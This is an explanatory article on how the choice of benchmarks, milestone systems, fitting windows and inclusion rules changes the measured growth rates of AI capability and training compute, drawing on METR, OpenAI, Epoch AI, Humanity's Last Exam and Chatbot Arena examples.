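# How the selection of benchmarks and milestones shapes reported AI progress curves

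## What is an AI progress curve, and which choices go into one?

An AI progress curve is a chart of some measure of artificial intelligence over time, or a line fitted to the chart's points. The measure may be an output, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, or an input, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers usually summarise the curve as a single growth rate, which reaches more people than the chart does. The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In February 2026, the Coast FM news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported from METR's chart that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology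 Review article, gave the doubling period on METR's original plot as four months.

Both numbers come from METR's own work. The plot shows each model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a line through the leading models from 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Starting the line in 2023 instead, using only the later points from the same set, gives 131 days, a little over four months.

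A quantity with a doubling time of d months doubles 12/d times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months, exactly 8 for four months, and about 11 for 3.5 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. After two years, a quantity with a seven-month doubling time has grown by a factor of about 11, and one with a four-month doubling time by a factor of 64. Rounding also matters more when the doubling time is short. Going from 7 months to 6.5 raises the yearly factor from 3.3 to 3.6, while going from 3.5 to 3 raises it from 11 to 16. An online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent pace at about "10x per year", a compromise between a 3-month doubling time for models from 2025 alone (16 times a year) and a 4-month one for models from 2024 and 2025 together (8 times).

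Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe that large investments in AI infrastructure, and the policy debates about it, depend on how quickly capabilities are advancing. Forecasters extrapolate from these rates. The "10x" essay extends its 3.5-month pace through 2027 and projects that models will be able to do tasks worth six months of human work by early 2028. Companies have also begun to include rates of progress in their safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on capabilities progressing at twice their earlier pace.

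### The parts of a progress curve

The first choice in drawing an AI progress curve is which quantity to plot. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a physical count, though outsiders often have to estimate it. Capability can't be counted this way. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's plot with the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Instruments measure the gas directly, whereas a time horizon is estimated by fitting a statistical model to a table of successes and failures. The analyst uses release dates only afterwards, to plot the estimates against time and fit a trend line. Such a capability curve therefore depends on two fits, and a choice made in either can change its slope.

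Another choice is which benchmarks to use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics fixed in advance. According to the same paper, rankings of models are fragile because they can change with the choice of benchmark. A curve also leaves out any ability that has no good benchmark; the paper's example is continual learning over long periods. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different heights. This suggests that changing the tasks can move a curve far up or down without changing its slope much, although that isn't guaranteed.

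A test can also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, many leading models ended up in the high 80s, only a few percentage points apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A curve that follows MMLU alone goes flat at that point, even if the models are still improving elsewhere. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called METR's own task suite "nearly saturated" only weeks after it was expanded. Saturation also makes the other choices matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that results grew more sensitive to the details of the analysis as the suite neared saturation, presumably because most of the information about the newest models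 now came from a few hard tasks.

A chart needs an inclusion rule for its systems, as it does for its tasks and benchmarks. This is the criterion, stated or not, for what enters the data. Many charts include only frontier models, those at or near the best of their time on the measure being charted. This makes sense for finding out what the best AI can do, but a system's results then help determine whether it is included, and a chart that keeps only record-breakers can never show a decline. Systems can also be missing for practical reasons. METR asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff time to test everything. In May 2026 it had no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

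The vertical axis can be linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and steady doubling looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, and the same data make a straight line. The line's slope is 1/d doublings per month, so analysts can calculate the doubling time, d, from it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that any talk of big or small leaps assumes a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. The horizontal axis usually shows the date of public release, though a developer may have had the finished model for months by then.

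The last two choices are the fitting window, which is the span of dates whose points the analyst uses, and the type of curve. A straight line adds the same amount every year, while an exponential multiplies by the same factor. A hyperbola's doubling time keeps shrinking, so it reaches infinity on a definite date. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It set the logistic curve aside because it had seen no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in them can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

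### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists met this problem well before anyone was charting language models. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. For example, in about 30 articles from a single journal that dealt with outliers in reaction times, "too slow" could mean the slowest 2.5% of responses, the slowest 10%, anything over 1,000 milliseconds or anything over 5,000, among other definitions. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

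To measure how often such freedom produces false positives, they simulated 15,000 experiments on random data that contained no effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty should falsely show an effect. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Allowing three more choices as well (whether to add participants if the first result was not significant, whether to control for gender, and whether to drop one of three conditions) raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and, by making similar choices, obtained a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger.

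Simmons and colleagues stress that none of this requires bad intent. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that it does not even require more than one analysis. Suppose a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, or only among women, a theory can explain either result. The researcher runs only the test that seems to fit the data and reports it honestly. Gelman and Loken write the result as T(y; φ(y)), where both the test T and the choice of analysis φ depend on the data y. The usual guarantees hold only for T(y; φ), with φ chosen beforehand. They distinguish this from fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best, and do not think most researchers fish.

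The forking path is easy to see in a progress curve. An analyst notices that the points rise faster from 2024, recalls that developers changed their training methods around then, and starts the trend line there. This may well be right, but if the points had risen faster from 2023, the analyst could have found a plausible reason to start there instead. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which applies the psychologists' argument to AI experiments, notes that with dozens of models available, the choice of which one to report can also come to depend on the outcome. Three defensible options for each of the six parts described above would allow 729 different charts.

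The comparison with psychology has limits, though. The 61% applies to tests for an effect in data that contain none, whereas AI capability has risen by large factors on almost every measure in use. Gelman and Loken themselves say that the problem shrinks when real differences are large and measurement error is small. The upward direction of the curves is therefore about as certain as an empirical finding gets. The slope is less certain, and a claimed change in slope is less certain still because it rests on fewer points. Some choices also have little effect on the slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times behind METR's chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the individual time horizons changed considerably more.

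### Five invented systems

An artificial example shows the size of the effect when nobody disputes the data. Suppose that one system appears each year for five years, and that they score 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64 on some open-ended measure. The logarithms to base 2 are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. A least-squares line, the usual way of fitting a trend, is the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. To get its slope, take each year's distance from the middle year (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2), multiply it by that year's logarithm, add up the products, which gives 15, and divide by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10. The slope is 1.5 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 8 months. The same calculation on other selections gives:

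| Systems in the fit | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.5 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| First three | 1.0 | 12 months | 2.0 times |
| Last three | 2.0 | 6 months | 4.0 times |
| All but the last | 1.3 | 9.2 months | 2.5 times |
| All but the first | 1.7 | 7.1 months | 3.2 times |

Every row is calculated correctly, but the choice of row changes the forecast. If the trend continues for three years from the latest score of 64, doubling every 12 months gives a score of 512, while doubling every 6 months gives 4,096.

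The first and last systems affect the slope most because they are furthest from the middle year. Leaving out the third does not change the slope, because it falls in the middle year. This is a problem in practice, since a nearly saturated test often measures the latest system worst.

The type of curve matters as well. A straight line through the raw scores rises by 14 points a year and gives the first system a score of about −11, which rules it out. A bent line that doubles every 12 months up to the third system and every 6 months afterwards passes through all five points exactly. This is weak evidence that progress sped up in the third year, because a line with four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) can easily fit five points closely.

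Suppose a second, cheaper system comes out in the fifth year and scores 8. Adding it to the other five lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 10.2, although the best system's score hasn't changed. The new system belongs on the chart if the analyst wants to track every notable release, but not if the aim is to track only the best system of each year.

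## How does the choice of milestone systems change the measured growth of training compute?

Published estimates of how fast training compute grows range from about 2x to more than 11x per year. The methods for estimating each system's compute were much the same, and most of the disagreement comes from the choice of systems and years.

### Estimating the compute of one system

Estimates of training compute cover only the run that produced the final model, mainly because papers rarely report failed runs or preliminary experiments. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication.

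Training compute can be estimated by counting operations or from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the usual shortcut for counting a language model's operations: 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network. Processing an example takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs.

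The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people take as the start of modern deep learning, OpenAI's researchers got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from the hardware. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.) Elsewhere they aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly affects the growth rate when growth is very large. An increase of 300,000 times is about 18 doublings, and a threefold error at one end is 1.6 doublings, which would change the rate by less than a tenth.

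### OpenAI's selected results

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given only a 7-fold increase over the same period.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the section of the post with the chart and methods, states its inclusion rule in one sentence. Results had to be relatively well known, have "used a lot of compute for their time", and have enough public information for an estimate. About 15 systems qualified. The post doesn't define "a lot", and the chart even includes DQN, a game-playing program that used about 1/200 as much compute as AlexNet.

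An appendix to the same post lists important results that used little compute and were not part of the trend. One is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in June 2017. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet had used nearly five years earlier. Measured from AlexNet to the Transformer, compute doubled about every 14 months, compared with about every 3.4 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. The AlphaGo Zero figure matches the fitted trend, but the Transformer arguably mattered more to later AI development.

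Amodei and Hernandez were open about measuring only how fast the largest runs were growing, and the Transformer doesn't belong on a chart of those. Readers go wrong when they take the 3.4-month doubling time as the pace of AI in general, or expect it to last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up by Alex Lyzhov, who added seven later systems and concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020 and the largest system of that year, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by more than 500 over that period.

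### The milestone rule

Sevilla and colleagues set out to collect many more systems under a more explicit rule. A milestone system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. Because recent papers had had little time to gather citations, they chose the systems from 2020 onwards by judgement. The final set contained 123 systems, dating from 1952 to 2022.

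They then removed a few systems whose compute was more than two standard deviations below the average (on a logarithmic scale) of systems published around the same time. Many of these came from fairly new areas, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They kept systems with unusually high compute because they wanted to study models at the frontier. So this sample also leans towards large systems, though far less than OpenAI's.

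A straight line fitted to the logarithm of training compute for the 91 remaining systems from 2012 to 2022 gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 6.7. The researchers calculated the interval by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time also multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two. Starting in 2010 instead of 2012 gave almost the same doubling time, 5.6 months. Before 2010, compute had doubled about every 21 months.

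The more debatable step was to split the recent systems into two groups. From late 2015, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo, a few systems from large companies used far more training compute than the rest. Sevilla and colleagues gave these a separate trend, with compute doubling about every 10 months. Compute for the remaining "regular-scale" systems kept doubling every 5 to 6 months. They picked the large-scale group by eye, then looked for a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice, and settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for the time. This is close to the forking path that Gelman and Loken warned about, since they chose the grouping after seeing the data. They acknowledge this openly and list 13 systems that could reasonably go in either group, including T5-3B, DALL-E and OpenAI Five.

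When the researchers lowered the threshold for large-scale systems to 0.54, that group grew from 20 systems to 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 months to 11.6, and the regular group's from 6.0 to 6.7. The exact threshold therefore matters little if the systems are split into two groups. It is harder to say whether they should be split, because the large-scale trend rests on so few systems. The confidence interval for its doubling time from 2016 to 2022 runs from 7.9 to 25.6 months, and the researchers acknowledge that its slower growth might be noise.

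### What accounts for the gap

Their analysis differed from OpenAI's in the number of systems, the period and the separate treatment of the large-scale group. An appendix to the paper takes the comparison apart by refitting the trend to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in December 2017:

| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
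| AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months |

A sample of twice as many systems from the same years, chosen by a different rule, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The larger sample therefore explains little of the gap between OpenAI's rate and the slower rate measured up to 2022. In doublings per year, OpenAI's rate is 3.5, the refit for the same period is 3.2, and the rate up to 2022 is 2.1, so about four-fifths of the gap appears only when the later years are included. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a short summary of the paper, instead attributes the slower rate to having about ten times more data.

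Sevilla and colleagues write that either the longer period or the split between large-scale and regular-scale systems is enough to explain the difference. The longer period is enough, but the split explains less by their own figures. Within OpenAI's years, excluding the large systems lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, about half of the way to 5.7 when measured in doublings per year. Over the whole period, training compute doubles every 5.7 months both for regular-scale systems and for all systems together. The split therefore affects conclusions about the largest systems, but not the headline rate.

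In the first column of the table, growth is faster in each part of the period than in the whole, because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts there at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. AlphaGo Zero and its relatives pulled up the end of the first line, while most of the systems that followed were much smaller. The period therefore accounts for most of the gap partly because of which systems happened to fall at its end. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 31 systems. Its interval, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes both OpenAI's rate and the later one.

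The researchers offer two readings. Either a single trend slowed down after 2017, or a new trend of very expensive projects split off in 2015 and OpenAI's sample mixed it with the older one. They prefer the second reading, because the single trend failed to predict what came after 2017 and because companies had begun to spend far more than before; one estimate put AlphaGo Zero's cost at $35 million. However, they aren't confident in the distinction.

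### Why the upper edge has its own slope

Choosing systems for their high compute changes the slope of the trend only if the ratio between their compute and that of typical systems changes over time. If the largest systems always used 100 times as much compute as typical ones, their trend line would be higher on a logarithmic chart but have the same slope. Between 2012 and 2017, the ratio grew quickly.

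A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Ordinary systems quadruple their compute every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 256 in the fifth. In the third year, a few rich companies start a second series of systems, which uses 1,024 units and then doubles annually to 4,096. Compute doubles every 6 months in the ordinary series and every 12 months in the large one. But a single line fitted to all eight systems gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, shorter than in either series, because the large systems appear only in the later years and make the line steeper. Ending the data in the third year, when the first large system appears, gives 3.3 months. Using all five years but keeping only the largest system from each gives 3.6 months.

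A rule that favours large systems biased the measured growth rate upwards before 2018. It biased the rate downwards for some years afterwards, because training compute grew more slowly in large-scale systems than in the others. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expected their preference for notable systems to lengthen the measured doubling time.

Charts that keep only record-breakers are especially fragile, because one or two systems can determine which others are included. For 2016 to 2022, the researchers found seven systems that had set a record for compute. When they left out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master, there were nine, because several later systems now counted as records. The doubling time fell modestly, from 8.5 months to 7.5.

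### Epoch AI's cross-checks

By 2024 the collection held 333 compute estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. Epoch AI, which maintains it, measured the trend again in several ways and concluded that compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. The factor was 4.1 for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024 and 5.3 for frontier models, now defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

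The new definition of "frontier" also changed the measured growth rate. Under the 2022 threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, the enlarged data would have given growth of 3.7 times a year. Epoch AI preferred the top ten because a few outliers or small systems affect it less. The exact cut-off mattered little, since every choice from the top 5 to the top 20 gave between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. As with the threshold in the earlier paper, the type of rule affected the result more than the exact number in it.

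The training compute of language models grew much faster at first, by 9.5 times a year from June 2017. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, the training compute of the top ten language models grew about 5 times a year. For the leading models of individual companies, the rate was 5.3 times a year at OpenAI, 4.9 at Google DeepMind and 7.1 at Meta, with wide uncertainty intervals. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave 10.9 times a year, nearly the 2018 rate, but with an interval from 4 to 63.

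| Systems in the fit | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: selected results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues: milestones in OpenAI's period | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues: all milestones | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues: large-scale group | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
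| Epoch AI: notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI: top ten | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI: top ten without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI: notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
| Epoch AI: top ten language models | 2020–2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0 times |

The agreement around 4 to 5 times a year is reassuring, but less so than it would be from four separate measurements, because all these fits draw on one database and many of the same models appear in several of them. A large language model from Google, for example, can count in every one. Among frontier models, the analysts found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, or 3.3 with them. They excluded these two models as atypical because most of the compute went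 into simulating games. For notable models as a whole, they found no clear change of pace but could not rule out an acceleration. Since February 2022, the rate had been 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, allows a partial test of the published growth rates. The analysts estimate that it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They extrapolated from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25. The 5.7-month doubling time from 2022 gives 1.9 × 10^25, which is closer to the estimate. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives about 15 times the estimate, and the large-scale group's 10-month doubling time gives one-sixth of it.

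That result depends on the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. Starting there, the 10-month rate gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-4, while the 5.7-month rate gives a figure 27 times too high. Either rate can be defended if the projection starts from a system on that rate's trend line. The GPT-4 estimate is also uncertain because it rests on second-hand reports. Epoch AI puts such estimates in its least certain class, with a margin of 31 times in either direction. The test is evidence against another five years of growth at OpenAI's old pace, but it can't show which of the slower rates is correct.

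### When developers stop disclosing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the top five, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. A separate list of Epoch AI's key findings gives an interval of 4 to 6 for the annual growth factor.

Yet in September 2026 the same list still had Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times GPT-3's compute, or growth of about 3.2 times a year from May 2020 to September 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly recently, or larger ones exist whose compute outsiders can't estimate, or both. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes training runs scaling more slowly while developers kept adding computing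 capacity.

In 2018 a system needed published details to get onto the chart. The largest systems usually had them then, but now they often have the fewest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their most resource-intensive models. In the report's chart, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably reflects missing data more than a halt in model growth.

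Analysts fill such gaps in compute data with indirect estimates. They can fit a curve of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then use it to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they are derived from that relationship. The estimates could also distort the growth trend. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores higher for the same compute, and the method overestimates the compute used. The analysts try to limit this error by comparing only models of similar efficiency.

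Other estimates are inferred from how a model probably compares with others. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. It reasons that Opus 4 used more compute than Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose figure is also an estimate, and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. This approach is sensible, and leaving such models out would probably distort the chart more. But an estimate that assumes normal scaling between generations will tend to fall near the existing trend line, so it provides little evidence that the trend continues.

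The rule for notable models has also changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the guide to the database's criteria as of June 2026, requires more than 5,000 citations, where the original paper required 1,000. A model can now also qualify on cost alone if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive run so far, whichever is greater. This ties inclusion to the quantity being plotted. Few systems of the early 2010s could have cost that much, so the new test mainly adds expensive recent models, which would tend to steepen the line.

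What counts as training is also becoming less clear. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it's an open question whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. AlphaGo Zero's figure includes the compute for the games it played to produce its own data. Leaving out the compute used to generate a language model's data makes growth since 2017 look slower than it would under one consistent definition.

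Partly for such reasons, analysts have begun to measure computing capacity directly, which avoids choosing among models. According to the studies listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* in autumn 2026, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was 2.5 times the level of a year before, and compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. These figures can't replace measurements of models' training compute, though, because a company can use new chips to serve customers or run experiments without making any single training run larger.

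## How do benchmarks get chosen, and what does that do to the slope?

Unlike training compute, a benchmark score has no natural unit. It is the percentage of correct answers on the questions someone chose to include, so the choice of questions alone can make a capability curve steeper or flatter. Benchmark makers, AI companies and analysts all influence that choice, usually for sensible reasons.

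### Which tests are in the set

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of tests affects which model ranks first. It took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, then a standard set of eight language tasks that ranks models by their average score, and recalculated the average for every smaller set of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. They also produced nearly 60 different orderings of the top three models, and nearly 60 of the top five.

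They found the same in computer vision, with 32 models and 19 image tasks. They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between the ranking on a single task and the ranking by overall average was about 0.60, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of models in five. Many of the language models were variations on one design and probably had similar scores, which makes their ranking easy to change.

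Newer work on language models finds steadier rankings, except among close rivals. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, searched five benchmarks for questions on which one family of models does better or worse than its general ability predicts. They then ranked the models again using only questions with little or no such difference. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.90 to 0.95. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47% of the pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with randomly chosen questions.

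For models that handle both images and text, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that even five benchmarks picked at random preserve the models' ranking reasonably well, because scores on different benchmarks are largely correlated. Absolute scores are less stable. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing the mix of questions moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

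Two tests can rank every model identically and still give very different slopes. Suppose that five models, released a year apart, score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% on one test and 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60% on another. Over four years, the best score triples on the first test and grows 60-fold on the second. Stable rankings help someone choose which model to buy, but they reveal little about the growth rate, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Small changes in ranking also have little effect on the slope, because a curve drawn through the best scores hardly moves when two models a point apart swap places.

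### Questions that current models fail

Benchmark makers often set the difficulty by testing questions on existing models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for an exam of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. The organisers rejected any question the models answered correctly, but a multiple-choice question could go through if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions proved too hard for the models and went on to human reviewers. A $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best questions.

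The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and 13.4% for o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Regression to the mean is one reason for caution. When someone selects cases for an extreme result on a noisy measure, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions. The current model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 600 easier questions and a 10% chance on each of 400 harder ones, so it scores 58%. The organisers keep only the questions it gets wrong on one try, on average 60 of the easier ones and 360 of the harder ones, so its initial score on these 420 is zero. On a second try, it gets 54 of the easier and 36 of the harder ones right and scores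 21%, although the model hasn't changed.

Suppose its successor has a 95% chance of answering each easier question correctly and a 30% chance for each harder one. The last column shows a stricter filter, which keeps only questions the current model fails twice.

| | All 1,000 questions | 420 failed once | 330 failed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model during selection | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Current model, retested | 58% | 21% | 11% |
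| Successor | 69% | 39% | 31% |
| Successor's score relative to the retest | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |

The same improvement adds 11 points on the full set and about 20 on the most strictly filtered one. Retesting removes the jump from zero, but the filter has also excluded most of the questions with little room for improvement.

Real models are less random than this and tend to repeat their mistakes. A model that always failed the same questions would score zero on the retest too, while an equally able model that failed different questions would do much better. The bias is therefore worst when comparing the models used to filter the questions with the ones that came next. Comparing two later models is fairer, because neither was used to select the questions.

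*ReThinker* (2026) lists a score of about 25% for Grok 4, a 2025 model, on the text-only questions, roughly nine times GPT-4o's first score. Much of the increase is surely real, but we can't tell how much without also running both models on the questions that the filter rejected.

The filter can also raise the share of questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked as failing it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong answers and the models solve 80% of the rest. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones survive, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21% before any human review. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a July 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the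 answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Such errors cap honest scores below 100%, and a curve that approaches the cap will flatten early.

### Which results get published

A company can also test first and decide afterwards what to show. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the scores. It counted 27 variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The paper acknowledges that several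 of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

A measured score is partly luck, so the best of several scores is on average too high. If the scores of a company's variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ. Singh and colleagues estimated this advantage by simulation. Their paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which imply a σ of about 65 and 27 points respectively.

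LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of only 5. The two sides seem to be counting different things. With 3,000 votes, chance alone gives a score a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score some 14 points too high. That excess is close to LMArena's figure and fades as users cast new votes, whereas real differences between variants persist. LMArena considers finding the best variant a proper use of a leaderboard, which is reasonable if the winner is better in general, but less so if it merely suits the people who vote on this site.

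Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

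LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It promised to mark a company's scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison thought an earlier reply had skipped the main point, which was that letting companies test dozens of models and publish only the best score gives them a strong incentive to game the leaderboard. He added that the unpublished scores would help outsiders see how well companies were doing at building models. Outsiders can at least check whether a published lead is larger than luck would give the top scorer among many equally good models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) runs this check on public leaderboards, without claiming that any company tested in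 secret.

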